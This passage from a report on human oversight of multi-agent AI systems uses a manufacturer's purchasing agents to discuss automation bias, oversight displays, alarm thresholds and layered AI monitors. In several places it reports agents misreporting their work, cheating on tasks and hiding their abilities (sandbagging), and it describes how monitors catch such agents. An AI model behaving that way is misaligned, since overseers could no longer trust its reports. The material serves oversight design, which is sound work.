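Removing competing work has some of the most direct support, since people in the 1993 experiments monitored well when they had nothing else to do. At the manufacturer, whoever is on duty should therefore not also handle purchases or emails. Overseers would still need breaks, because removing other work doesn't remove the effects of long watches.

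Overseers can also record their own judgment before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues advise this because a recommendation can pull a person's opinion towards it, and because the record lets someone examine the decision later. Recording a judgment first should also help prevent the most common error in the life-support experiments, accepting a diagnosis without opening the evidence. It may help less when people look at the evidence without taking it in. To guard against that, an overseer could type in the account number from the supplier's last verified invoice, and software could compare it with the new number.

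Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and independent judgment takes time. If the manufacturer's overseers spent three minutes instead of 45 seconds on each of the six largest payments every hour, they would have time for 18 fewer ordinary reviews, which seems worthwhile.

There is little evidence that keeping some work manual prevents the loss of skill. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people switched between manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks, and their performance didn't suffer when they returned to manual control. Ten minutes is too short to test whether skills fade over months. The Polish doctors continued to do some examinations without AI, about 34 each over the three months, but their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, occasional manual work may not be enough to prevent it.

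Feedback might make manual practice more useful. Each overseer at the manufacturer could handle a few purchases a week from request to order without the agents, then compare the result with what the agents would have chosen. This would cost little to try, but the company should measure whether people who do it catch more faults.

Varying the work is also promising but largely untested. People in the flight simulator stayed alert when the system's reliability changed every ten minutes, but a company can't sensibly make its agents worse on purpose. It could instead vary how many seeded faults appear, or switch people between doing the same work with and without assistance, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

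Adding a second person does not necessarily help. In a study of automation bias in crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the system failed to announce, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Two people who look at the same recommendation can make the same mistake. If the manufacturer wants a second review of its largest payments, the second reviewer should start from the original documents, without seeing the conclusions of the agent or the first reviewer.

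Training works better if people experience the system failing. In the life-support experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them, and Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than good experience did. Explaining the risk alone has narrower effects. In the crew study, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A warning may teach people to question a system's output without helping them notice problems it has failed to flag.

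The manufacturer's training should therefore include cases where every agent reports success and every automatic check passes. It could replay the order from the supplier whose safety certificate was about to expire, and ask overseers to find the problem from the original documents. Participants in the coding study resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They made additional checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second round they chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better. Practice with this kind of task may explain part of the gain. Their confidence still didn't reliably indicate whether they had succeeded. If the effect of a visible failure fades as quickly as the study suggests, one training day a year will not be enough.

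Telling overseers that they are accountable probably won't achieve much by itself. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this was a correlation the researchers found afterwards. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. The manufacturer should therefore keep a copy of what was on the screen when an overseer approved a payment, because the overseer may misremember it after a forged invoice gets through.

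## Designing displays that show what the agents are doing together

People often accept a wrong answer because they never open the evidence against it. A good display can show them that evidence, but it has to leave out nearly everything else, because the manufacturer's thirty purchasing agents write 12,000 words a minute. Designers can use the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving the facts, understanding them and anticipating what comes next) to choose what to show.

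### Working back from the decision

Many interfaces for AI agents are designed around the data that is easiest to supply rather than what a person needs to notice. Passi and Singh (2026) criticise this practice in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. For example, a scrolling log of an agent's tool use is easy to build but does little to help anyone spot when the agent accepts a false result.

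Alternatively, for each handoff, a designer can start with a decision the overseer may have to make and ask what the overseer would need to anticipate, understand and see to make it. In the earlier example, the supplier's safety certificate expires on Friday, but the first agent's summary left out that date. The overseer may have to decide whether to hold the order for the following week.

| Handoff | What the overseer must see | What they must understand | What they must anticipate |
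|---|---|---|---|
| From certificate check to ranking | The expiry date, with a link to the certificate | "Certified" is true only until Friday | Later deliveries may lack a valid certificate |
| From ranking to ordering | The supplier's rank and the facts behind it | First place depends on the certificate | The next agent will order from this supplier |
| From ordering to payment | The delivery date beside the expiry date | The parts will arrive after the certificate expires | A deposit will leave the bank at 3 p.m. and be hard to recover |

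The overseer needs to watch only the last of the three handoffs. The conflict first becomes visible there, when the two dates can appear side by side, and there is still time to stop the deposit. This works only if the agents pass on the expiry date in the first two handoffs.

### Keeping facts intact between agents

A structured handoff record is a form with fixed fields that accompanies a task. Some developers already improvise something similar. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once. One of them gave each agent the specification, the prior state, the plan and the work done so far.

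The manufacturer's record could hold the goal, what a person authorised, the important facts with their dates and sources, and anything that must not change. It should also list what the agent assumed and what it looked for but couldn't find. In the first user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of twelve attempts, it couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed.

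Fixed fields also let ordinary software compare facts across handoffs. If the certification's expiry date and the delivery date each have their own field, a simple rule can find every order that will arrive after the certification expires, and the overseer sees only those. Software can't do this reliably when the only record is a paragraph that describes the supplier as certified.

An agent can still fill in a field wrongly or report a payment that never went through. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a prototype that records what should change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently show. For example, postponing a briefing should change the calendar entry but not a flight booking. A separate AI checker rechecks the applications before the system marks the task as complete.

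In their experiment, 37 people used this display and a chat interface. With the new display, they felt more able to recover from problems and trusted the agent more. Yang and colleagues replayed the same agent actions in both, so the difference came from the display. This isn't evidence that people would catch more faults, and extra trust is harmful if the agent is unreliable. The independent check seems more useful for the manufacturer, which could confirm payments against the bank's own records.

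### Showing the rules the work must obey

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990, mainly for process plants. The designer works out what must always be true of the system and displays it so that a violation stands out. In a water tank, for example, the inflow minus the outflow must match the rise in level. An operator who can see all three can spot a leak, even if nobody designed an alarm for it.

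Purchasing also has rules of this kind. The number of parts on order shouldn't exceed the number the factories need, and the company shouldn't pay for more than it has received, apart from agreed deposits. If one bar shows that the factories need 400 pumps and the bar beside it shows 800 on order, an overseer can see the duplicate order even though each order looks reasonable by itself.

Passi and Singh describe a researcher who used much the same principle in a biology laboratory. An agent classified the leg movements of fruit flies, and the researcher checked a plot of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines rose and fell together, something had gone wrong. The researcher could see this without reading any of the agent's steps. But the plot would still look right if the agent shifted every label by one video frame. Similarly, the bars for the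 pumps would look right even if the payment were going to a fraudster's account. This kind of display can reveal unexpected faults, but only if they disrupt a pattern that somebody chose to show.

### Showing an agent's reasons

The agent-transparency model of Jessie Chen and colleagues deals with what the agent is trying to do rather than the state of the work. It has three levels, adapted from those of situation awareness. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* lists them as the agent's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and the outcomes it predicts. The model can be combined with ecological displays, which a US Army Research Laboratory report discusses as one way to make an agent's plans and logic visible.

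*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the model. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and an agent recommended two plans for each mission. The display showed the basic plan, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan and reasoning with predictions and uncertainty. In three of the eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. With more transparency, participants made better decisions about when to follow the agent, and they trusted it more. Their workload and response times did not increase.

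Later results are less consistent. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies in which transparency could improve performance, but adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further. DST Group, an Australian defence research agency, compared several experiments and found no clear answer on how much information to show or what kind. For example, information about uncertainty made one interface seem less usable, but in Mercado's experiment usability ratings rose when the display included reasoning and uncertainty.

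Mercado's participants considered one recommendation at a time, from an agent that was often wrong. The manufacturer's overseers would have far more to read, and errors would be much rarer. It would make sense to show an agent's reasons only for actions awaiting approval, and to keep them to a line or two. Each reason also needs a link to evidence because, as Passi and Singh warn, a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

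### Graphs and zooming

An interaction graph shows agents or their actions as points and the handoffs between them as lines. It can show where a fact came from, which is difficult to trace in a chronological log. But thirty agents form 435 possible pairs, so a graph of everything they send one another would be too tangled to read. A graph of a single purchase might have five or six points and be readable at a glance.

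The user studies of such graphs are small and mostly concern finished or failed runs. In a test of *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which draws a coding agent's run as a graph, five people gave 21 correct answers out of 25. They had all used a command-line viewer first, so practice may have helped. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a tool that draws an overview of a conversation between agents and lets developers edit a message and try again. Six people used it to summarise the errors in two failed runs, and later tests covered correcting those errors. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) presents a prototype of a layered display for people who supervise several agents, but it is not evidence that such a display works.

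A display can also let people zoom in from an overview of all the agents. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agents running, each in its own terminal window. The colleague can't see how the agents relate to one another, or how a decision in one window affects work in another. Adomaitis suggests learning from strategy games, where players look over the whole map, notice trouble and zoom in on it.

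In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows a timeline of each agent's run, with more detailed views behind it. Eight people answered questions about finished runs in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds in an existing viewer. Their accuracy was 93%, compared with 80% in the existing viewer, or about 84% without one score of 50%.

These questions were about specific facts, and participants knew from the quiz where to look for them. An overseer at the manufacturer has to notice that something is wrong before knowing what to look for. The test therefore shows that people can find details faster with a better layout, but not that they will know when to zoom in. The participants also weren't steering live agents.

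### One screen for thirty agents

The manufacturer's screen should be organised by purchase rather than by agent, because the faults that are hardest to find lie between agents. It could have four parts:

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A strip along the top | Money committed today against the budget, and the age of the oldest approval request |
| The approval queue | Up to six requests, most urgent first, with the amount, the reason for the hold and the time when the action becomes hard to reverse |
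| The selected purchase | Bars for parts needed, ordered, delivered and paid for; the path between agents; conflicting facts side by side, with links to the original documents |
| A list of changes | Anything important that has changed since the overseer last looked |

For the supplier with the expiring certificate, the queue might show an €18,000 deposit, scheduled for 3 p.m., for parts that will arrive five days after the certificate expires. When the overseer selects it, the certificate and the order appear side by side. If the whole screen holds about 240 words, reading it all takes a minute, but most glances will be much shorter.

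To fill in the last column of the queue, the company has to classify its agents' actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an interface from Microsoft Research for agents that use a web browser, has developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. An AI model then judges the actions labelled "maybe". Yang and colleagues add a useful category for actions that someone can compensate for but not undo, such as an order that the supplier will cancel for a fee.

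The screen shows what each check compared, rather than a general green tick, which can reassure people about things that nobody checked. It leaves out the agents' messages, their reasoning on routine orders, completed purchases and any sign of which agents are busy.

Because of these omissions, an overseer won't notice two agents exchanging strange messages until the exchange affects a purchase, and may never see a purchase that breaks no rule. Overseers therefore still need to sample ordinary purchases and read their full records. The alarm settings determine how far a figure must move before the screen alerts overseers.

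### Raw traces and AI-written summaries

Reading full records is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A summary might take a minute to read, but it could omit or misstate the one fact that matters.

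Raw traces can mislead people too. In the first Magentic-UI study, a participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to an online shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. A trace may accurately record what an agent said but not what happened. It is most reliable where it includes independent evidence, such as a screenshot, a bank's confirmation or the supplier's original document.

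The second study tested three kinds of summary on twelve people, who had to judge whether an agent's answer was correct. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with clickable citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, people recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. The study tested the designs on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a tidy flowchart may encourage that mistake.

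For the third study, the researchers linked a checklist to the full trace and tested it on twelve new people. Those who recognised a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds using the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% without it. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. The researchers suggest that the prominent green ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

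The checklists were written by hand, and if the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist repeated the claim. An AI-written checklist could add its own errors.

The choice between traces and summaries affects each level of awareness differently. At the first level, a summary makes facts easier to see, but the overseer won't see an expiry date that it leaves out. At the second, a summary can bring together facts from several agents, but it may also pass on the agents' own mistaken interpretation. For anticipation, a trace is limited because it covers only the past. A summary can include predictions, but the bank's list of scheduled payments is a better guide to when money will leave.

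The manufacturer could let an AI model select facts for the screen but have software copy the dates, amounts and account numbers directly from the original documents. Every statement should link to its source, and "not found" should look different from both "correct" and "wrong". Overseers should also compare a few summaries with the full traces each week. This check works only if people can understand the agents' messages, and Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents can gradually become unreadable to humans.

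### Seeing activity and controlling it

Passi and Singh mainly criticize builders and policymakers for relying on users to catch an agent's mistakes without giving them the authority or resources to supervise it effectively. In their view, raw data about an agent's activity doesn't give overseers the knowledge they need. They argue that overseers need knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of its actions, meaningful control over it and the chance to intervene in time. Builders tend to concentrate on intervention because a pause button or a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. But a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh therefore want transparency to be "actionable, not exhaustive".

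In another case from the fly laboratory, an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of flies and produced a figure within the permitted range. The researchers later found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. A display of progress and results would have shown this as a success.

Some designers are much more optimistic. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) presents a dashboard with charts of what agents are doing and how often people intervene, and says it lets organisations manage thousands of agents in a controlled and informed way. Such charts could show that interventions had doubled since yesterday, but not which deposit an overseer should stop. Zhao and colleagues make the more modest claim that people need to be able to observe agents before they can trust them with work. Passi and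 Singh would probably agree, since observation is one of their four conditions, but how much control a better view brings is a harder question.

*ParallelPilot* reports the most direct test so far. Sixteen developers supervised coding agents on two small projects, with 20 minutes and six tasks for each. On one project they used a new tool that helped them divide up the work, logged each agent's session and showed on a dashboard which agents had finished or needed help. On the other they used only GitHub Copilot, an ordinary coding assistant.

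| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Only the first three differences were statistically significant. Four of the developers found the agents' work easier to verify with the tool, three found it harder and nine found no difference. One described a tendency to keep going instead of inspecting the work deeply. Another spoke of "giving up my internal representation", meaning their own mental picture of the agents' progress.

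These results fit Passi and Singh's argument that observation is only one part of oversight, since the developers knew more about what their agents were doing without feeling significantly more in control. But the developers didn't have to review any code, so the experiment couldn't show whether the dashboard changed the number of faults they caught. They also watched a training video before using the tool, which may explain some of the gain in speed.

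Long and colleagues suggest combining the overview with quick ways back to the underlying evidence, which is a designer's response to the Data & Society report, though they did not write it as one. The suggestion is sensible, but accuracy hardly improved when the third Magentic-UI study tried something similar. Links seem to help people check a suspicion more than form one. The manufacturer's screen shows conflicting facts together to prompt suspicion, and the company would have to test whether this works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, so published results are a weak guide to daily work.

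The screen should also let overseers act on what they find. In the first Magentic-UI study, people could only accept or reject an action, and some wanted to propose an alternative. An overseer who finds the certificate problem might want to hold the deposit, ask for a renewed certificate or move the delivery date. Each option needs a working button, and the company has to give the overseer the authority to use it.

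### Looking away and coming back

People who supervise several agents often don't notice when one needs them. In interviews by Long and colleagues, developers said they most often missed agents' questions and errors, and sometimes returned to find that an agent had been stuck. One developer concentrated on a single window and then couldn't remember what they had told the agent in another.

But drawing attention to every request slows people down, because they need time to pick up their earlier work after an interruption. Suppose the manufacturer's two overseers share 72 approval requests an hour, and one of them is also reading a purchasing plan that takes ten minutes. That person gets a request every 100 seconds, or about six during the ten minutes. If they need 30 seconds to find their place each time, they lose three minutes, in addition to the time spent on reviews. It would be better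 for the colleague to take every request until the first overseer finishes reading. The colleague would then be busy 90% of the time, which is tolerable for ten minutes but not for a shift.

The display should group requests that can wait. Some participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked the agent's clarifying questions but wanted several in one interruption. The screen could save such questions for the next natural pause and interrupt only when waiting would allow harm. It could also let overseers leave themselves a short note before they turn away, such as "price checked, bank account still to do".

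After a five-minute break, an overseer has missed about 60 outside actions and 60,000 words. A replay would be useless, and even a shorter trace can be hard to return to. One Magentic-UI participant found it hard to go back to something they hadn't checked immediately, and others wanted to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the old one. The returning overseer needs to know which decisions are waiting, which facts have changed and which chances to intervene are about to expire. The log in *ParallelPilot* suits this purpose because it has three layers: a brief summary for catching up, a longer account of each session, and the raw record behind both.

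An automatic summary may also take away useful practice. Two of Long's developers said they remembered the work better because they had to work out for themselves what each agent had done every time they switched sessions. The manufacturer could ask returning overseers to look at the open purchases and say which ones worry them before the screen lists the changes. This exercise would take less than a minute, though nobody seems to have tested it with AI agents. The changes should then stay on the screen until the overseer has dealt with them.

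## Setting alarms that people will act on

Overseers on the loop can't read everything the agents write, so they depend on alarms to flag the few actions that may be harmful. An alarm can come from a simple rule, such as one that compares a delivery date with a certificate's expiry date, or from an AI model that scores every action. Harmful actions are so rare at the manufacturer that even a good detector of either kind will raise mostly false alarms.

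### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are true depends on how many actions are harmful (p), how many of the harmful ones set off the alarm (the hit rate, H) and how many of the sound ones do (the false-alarm rate, F):

share of alarms that are true = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The top line counts true alarms and the bottom line counts all alarms. The manufacturer's agents take 720 outside actions an hour, of which about 1.4 are harmful and 718.6 are sound. Even a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 36 false alarms an hour (5% of 718.6) and only about 1.3 true ones. The table compares this broad detector with a narrower one that goes off less readily.

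| | Broad detector | Narrow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| True alarms an hour | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| False alarms an hour | 36 | 3.6 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 3.5% | 22% |
| Harmful actions missed in an eight-hour shift | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Time to review the alarms, at 45 seconds each | 28 minutes an hour | 3.5 minutes an hour |

The two detectors are almost equally good at telling harmful actions from sound ones (in signal detection theory, d′ is 2.9 for the broad detector and 3.1 for the narrow one). They differ mainly in how suspicious an action must look to set off the alarm, and the company can change that threshold.

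There are 499 sound actions for every harmful one, so for half of its alarms to be true, a detector would have to be 499 times as likely to go off for a harmful action as for a sound one. The broad detector is only 18 times as likely, and the narrow one 140 times. As agents improve and harmful actions become rarer, a smaller share of alarms will be true. If only one action in 5,000 were harmful, the narrow detector's share of true alarms would fall from 22% to under 3%.

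### Choosing a detector and adding a human check

The broad detector seems good value if the only cost of overseers' attention is their pay. It produces about 112 extra false alarms for each extra true one. If each review costs €0.75 and overseers recognise half of the harmful actions they see, each additional harmful action caught costs about €170, which is less than the amount of many forged invoices.

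An alarm leads to action only if the overseer agrees with it. The joint catch rate, meaning the share of faults that the detector flags and the overseer confirms, is therefore the detector's hit rate multiplied by the share of true alarms that the overseer recognises. The human check can lower the catch rate but not raise it, because the overseer may dismiss a true alarm and never sees the faults the detector missed. The benefit is that the check removes most false alarms before they hold up any work.

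If overseers recognise 90% of true alarms, the joint catch rate is 81% with the broad detector and 63% with the narrow one. But if the broad detector's false alarms make overseers less careful and they recognise fewer than 70% of its true alarms, it does worse than the narrow detector with overseers who still recognise 90%. If overseers recognise half of the broad detector's true alarms, the joint rate is 45%.

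Such a drop is plausible because, with the broad detector, an overseer would dismiss about 28 false alarms for every true one, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The narrow detector also leaves more time for each alarm. In the same total time, overseers could spend six minutes on each one, enough to read the agents' messages that led to the action.

People may also disregard a detector that is better than they are. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an automatic aid about as good as these two (d′ of 3). On every trial the aid gave its judgment and its certainty. People performed poorly with the aid, close to the least efficient ways of combining two opinions that the researchers modelled. They used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgments. The manufacturer should therefore measure how often its overseers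 dismiss true alarms before it assumes a figure like 90%.

For this manufacturer, the narrow detector is the better starting point. The company can lower the threshold for particular actions, such as first payments to a new bank account, where a missed problem does far more harm than an unnecessary review.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it goes off, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had students do a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a system. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance and did more harm to overall performance.

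Relying less on an alarm isn't always bad. In Skitka's flight simulator study, people using an automated aid missed events that it failed to flag. Overseers who know that the narrow detector misses three in ten harmful actions have good reason to keep sampling ordinary orders.

False alarms don't always lead people to ignore true ones. A 2009 study of American air traffic control, which Wickens also led, found many false warnings of aircraft conflicts, but controllers at centres with more of them were no more likely to ignore a warning. Controllers can see at a glance why a warning went off, and a false one often involves aircraft that did come close. People may likewise find false alarms about invoices easier to tolerate if each alarm shows the two account numbers that don't match.

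An aid can also be so unreliable that people would do better without it. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of 20 studies and put this point at a reliability of about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which cites their review, puts it at around 75%, or a d′ of 1.35. People depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but below this point they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

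Applying that threshold directly to rare faults would be a mistake. If reliability means the share of correct judgments, the broad detector is 95% reliable even though more than 96% of its alarms are false, and a detector that never went off would be 99.8% reliable. The d′ figure is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common faults are. Both of the manufacturer's detectors are well above 1.35. A vendor's claim of "95% accuracy" is almost no help in predicting whether overseers will find the alarms worth answering, so the company should ask for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

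### How many alarms a person can handle

Chemical plants and power stations have long had too many alarms, and their engineers have agreed on limits. The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (current edition 2024), from a British-based association of industrial companies. The American standard ISA-18.2 uses similar limits.

According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the 1999 edition of the EEMUA guide set a goal of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes. It considered two in that time manageable and five probably excessive. In the ten minutes after a plant problem begins, fewer than ten alarms are manageable and more than 20 are hard to cope with. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", which ends when the rate falls below five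 in ten minutes.

Real plants have often far exceeded these limits. EEMUA's goal amounts to 144 alarms a day. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares that with averages of 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation, with peaks of 180 to 350 in ten minutes.

Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, from a maker of control systems, puts the most that an operator can manage over the long term at 12 alarms an hour. It recommends such targets as a starting point and explains that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that set them. By that limit, the broad detector would give each of the manufacturer's two overseers too many alarms, about 19 an hour, while the narrow one would give each of them two or three.

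These limits are far below the 56 routine reviews an hour that the same overseer could handle. Reviews come from a queue that the overseer is already working through, while an alarm interrupts other work and may require the overseer to diagnose and correct a problem. The manufacturer can use this difference by giving one detector two thresholds. Actions above the higher threshold interrupt an overseer, and those between the two go into a list for review within the hour. If the thresholds match the two detectors in the table, the list would receive about 33 actions an hour, including roughly one harmful action every three and a half hours. This arrangement suits only actions that someone can still reverse an hour later.

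Under IChemE's definition, an alarm must signal a problem that requires the operator to act, which is a useful test for each proposed alarm. "Agent 14 has retried a search" should not be an alarm, because the overseer has nothing to do. "Deposit of €18,000 leaves at 3 p.m. for parts that arrive after the certificate expires" would qualify, and it includes the time by which the overseer must act.

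If thirty agents copy the same trick for splitting orders and each sets off its own alarm within ten minutes, that would be a flood by any of these standards. The system should instead raise one alarm that lists the thirty orders and has a button to hold them all.

### 711 warnings in one box

A trading error at the bank Citigroup shows how a system can detect a fault hundreds of times without prompting anyone to stop it. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank's London broker £61.6 million in total. Each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the error.

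On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked one field that normally showed the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the screen showed the basket's actual value.

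At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could continue without reading the rest. According to the PRA, 65 of these were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the other 646 were soft warnings. The pop-up mixed both kinds in one list. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". One of the soft warnings concerned the size of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the software could not find the total.

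The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". After seven more orders dropped out, a trading algorithm began selling the remaining $189 billion in small slices that it would spread over the day.

The people who were supposed to watch the trades did no better. Within six seconds, the trading system issued 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally handled them was on leave, and the team covering for it, which usually monitored outside clients' orders, didn't escalate them. While European share prices fell, the covering team rang trading desks and read newswires to find out why. Another team's monitoring software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the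 orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

The trader found the mistake on a different screen. At 09:07 a risk system showed a rapidly growing bet against European shares, where the trader expected a large bet that they would rise. The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10, after several attempts. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

The warnings that morning were justified, because the basket really was thousands of times too large. But the software split one fault into 711 warnings, most of which described a single stock, and left out the basket's total value. A line saying "This basket is worth $444 billion" would have been much harder to miss. The trader did approve a second pop-up that showed a total, so a plain confirmation box is evidently a weak safeguard when someone believes they have already checked. The manufacturer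 could make its overseers type the amount of an unusually large payment, or show it beside the largest previous payment to that supplier.

The FCA put most weight on a control that needed no human attention, a hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Such a limit would have cancelled every order, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. Alarms are best kept for cases that need a person's judgment, and blocking a $444 billion sale of shares did not need any.

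An earlier incident at the same firm shows why alarms need ranking and grouping. In May 2018 a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the alert for the purchase and resubmitted part of it, but didn't see the alert for the sale until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase moved the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. According to the PRA, the monitoring system didn't link related orders or rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence. People overseeing purchasing agents would have the same problem if the alarms for a held delivery and its deposit appeared twenty lines apart.

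Thresholds also need regular review. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. The firm raised the limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and didn't review it again until after the 2022 incident. The manufacturer should give every temporary change to an alarm an end date.

### Using AI to screen the agents first

Simple rules can't judge whether a supplier's explanation is believable, so companies increasingly have AI models read what agents do and pass suspicious cases to people. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on records of agents at work that human reviewers had labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Catching more of the hidden-ability cases meant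 more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that such models are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where someone must catch nearly every case.

That performance is close to the broad detector's, so a single AI screen at this setting would overwhelm the manufacturer's overseers with false alarms. Screening in stages can do better. Suppose a second, more thorough model examines the 37 actions an hour that the broad detector flags, and passes on 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the sound ones. Overseers would then get 1.2 true alarms and 3.6 false ones an hour. That is as few false alarms as with the narrow detector, but the hit rate is 81% instead of 70%. The second model sees only one action in twenty, so it can use nearly twenty times as much computing on each one for the same total. The 10% figure may be optimistic, since the sound actions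 that reach the second model already look suspicious.

The AI company OpenAI screens its own agents in this way. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: probes of a model's internal activity, a model that reviews flagged cases, an agent that investigates them, and a fuller investigation. People respond only after all four. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, explains that the first layer takes little compute and runs on every token, or fragment of text, that a monitored model produces. The later layers examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events.

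OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something of concern. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because uncertainty leads to a pause, even when the team is too overloaded to reach a conclusion, but someone still has to carry out the pause.

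The time limits would be far too long for purchasing. If both steps took the full half-hour, the manufacturer's agents would take 720 more outside actions before anyone paused them. OpenAI's figures are for the training, testing and internal use of powerful models, where investigators may have to review a very long record. An alarm about one payment should take seconds to produce.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the models it covers, although this varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overall bill is unknown. For the manufacturer, monitoring would probably be cheaper than human review. Thirteen people reviewing every action at €60 an hour each would cost about €6,200 for an eight-hour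 shift, so monitoring would cost less unless the agents used more than €31,000 of computing in that time.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the screen checks single actions or groups of them. After problems with a model that worked alone for long periods, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. The manufacturer could similarly screen each purchase as a whole. If a purchase takes ten outside actions, the agents handle 72 purchases an hour, and about one in 50 contains a harmful action. If the screen still caught 90% of harmful cases and flagged 5% of harmless ones, overseers would get 1.3 true alarms and 3.5 false ones an hour. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% would be harder because a purchase offers more opportunities for a false alarm than a single action does, but the possible gain is large.

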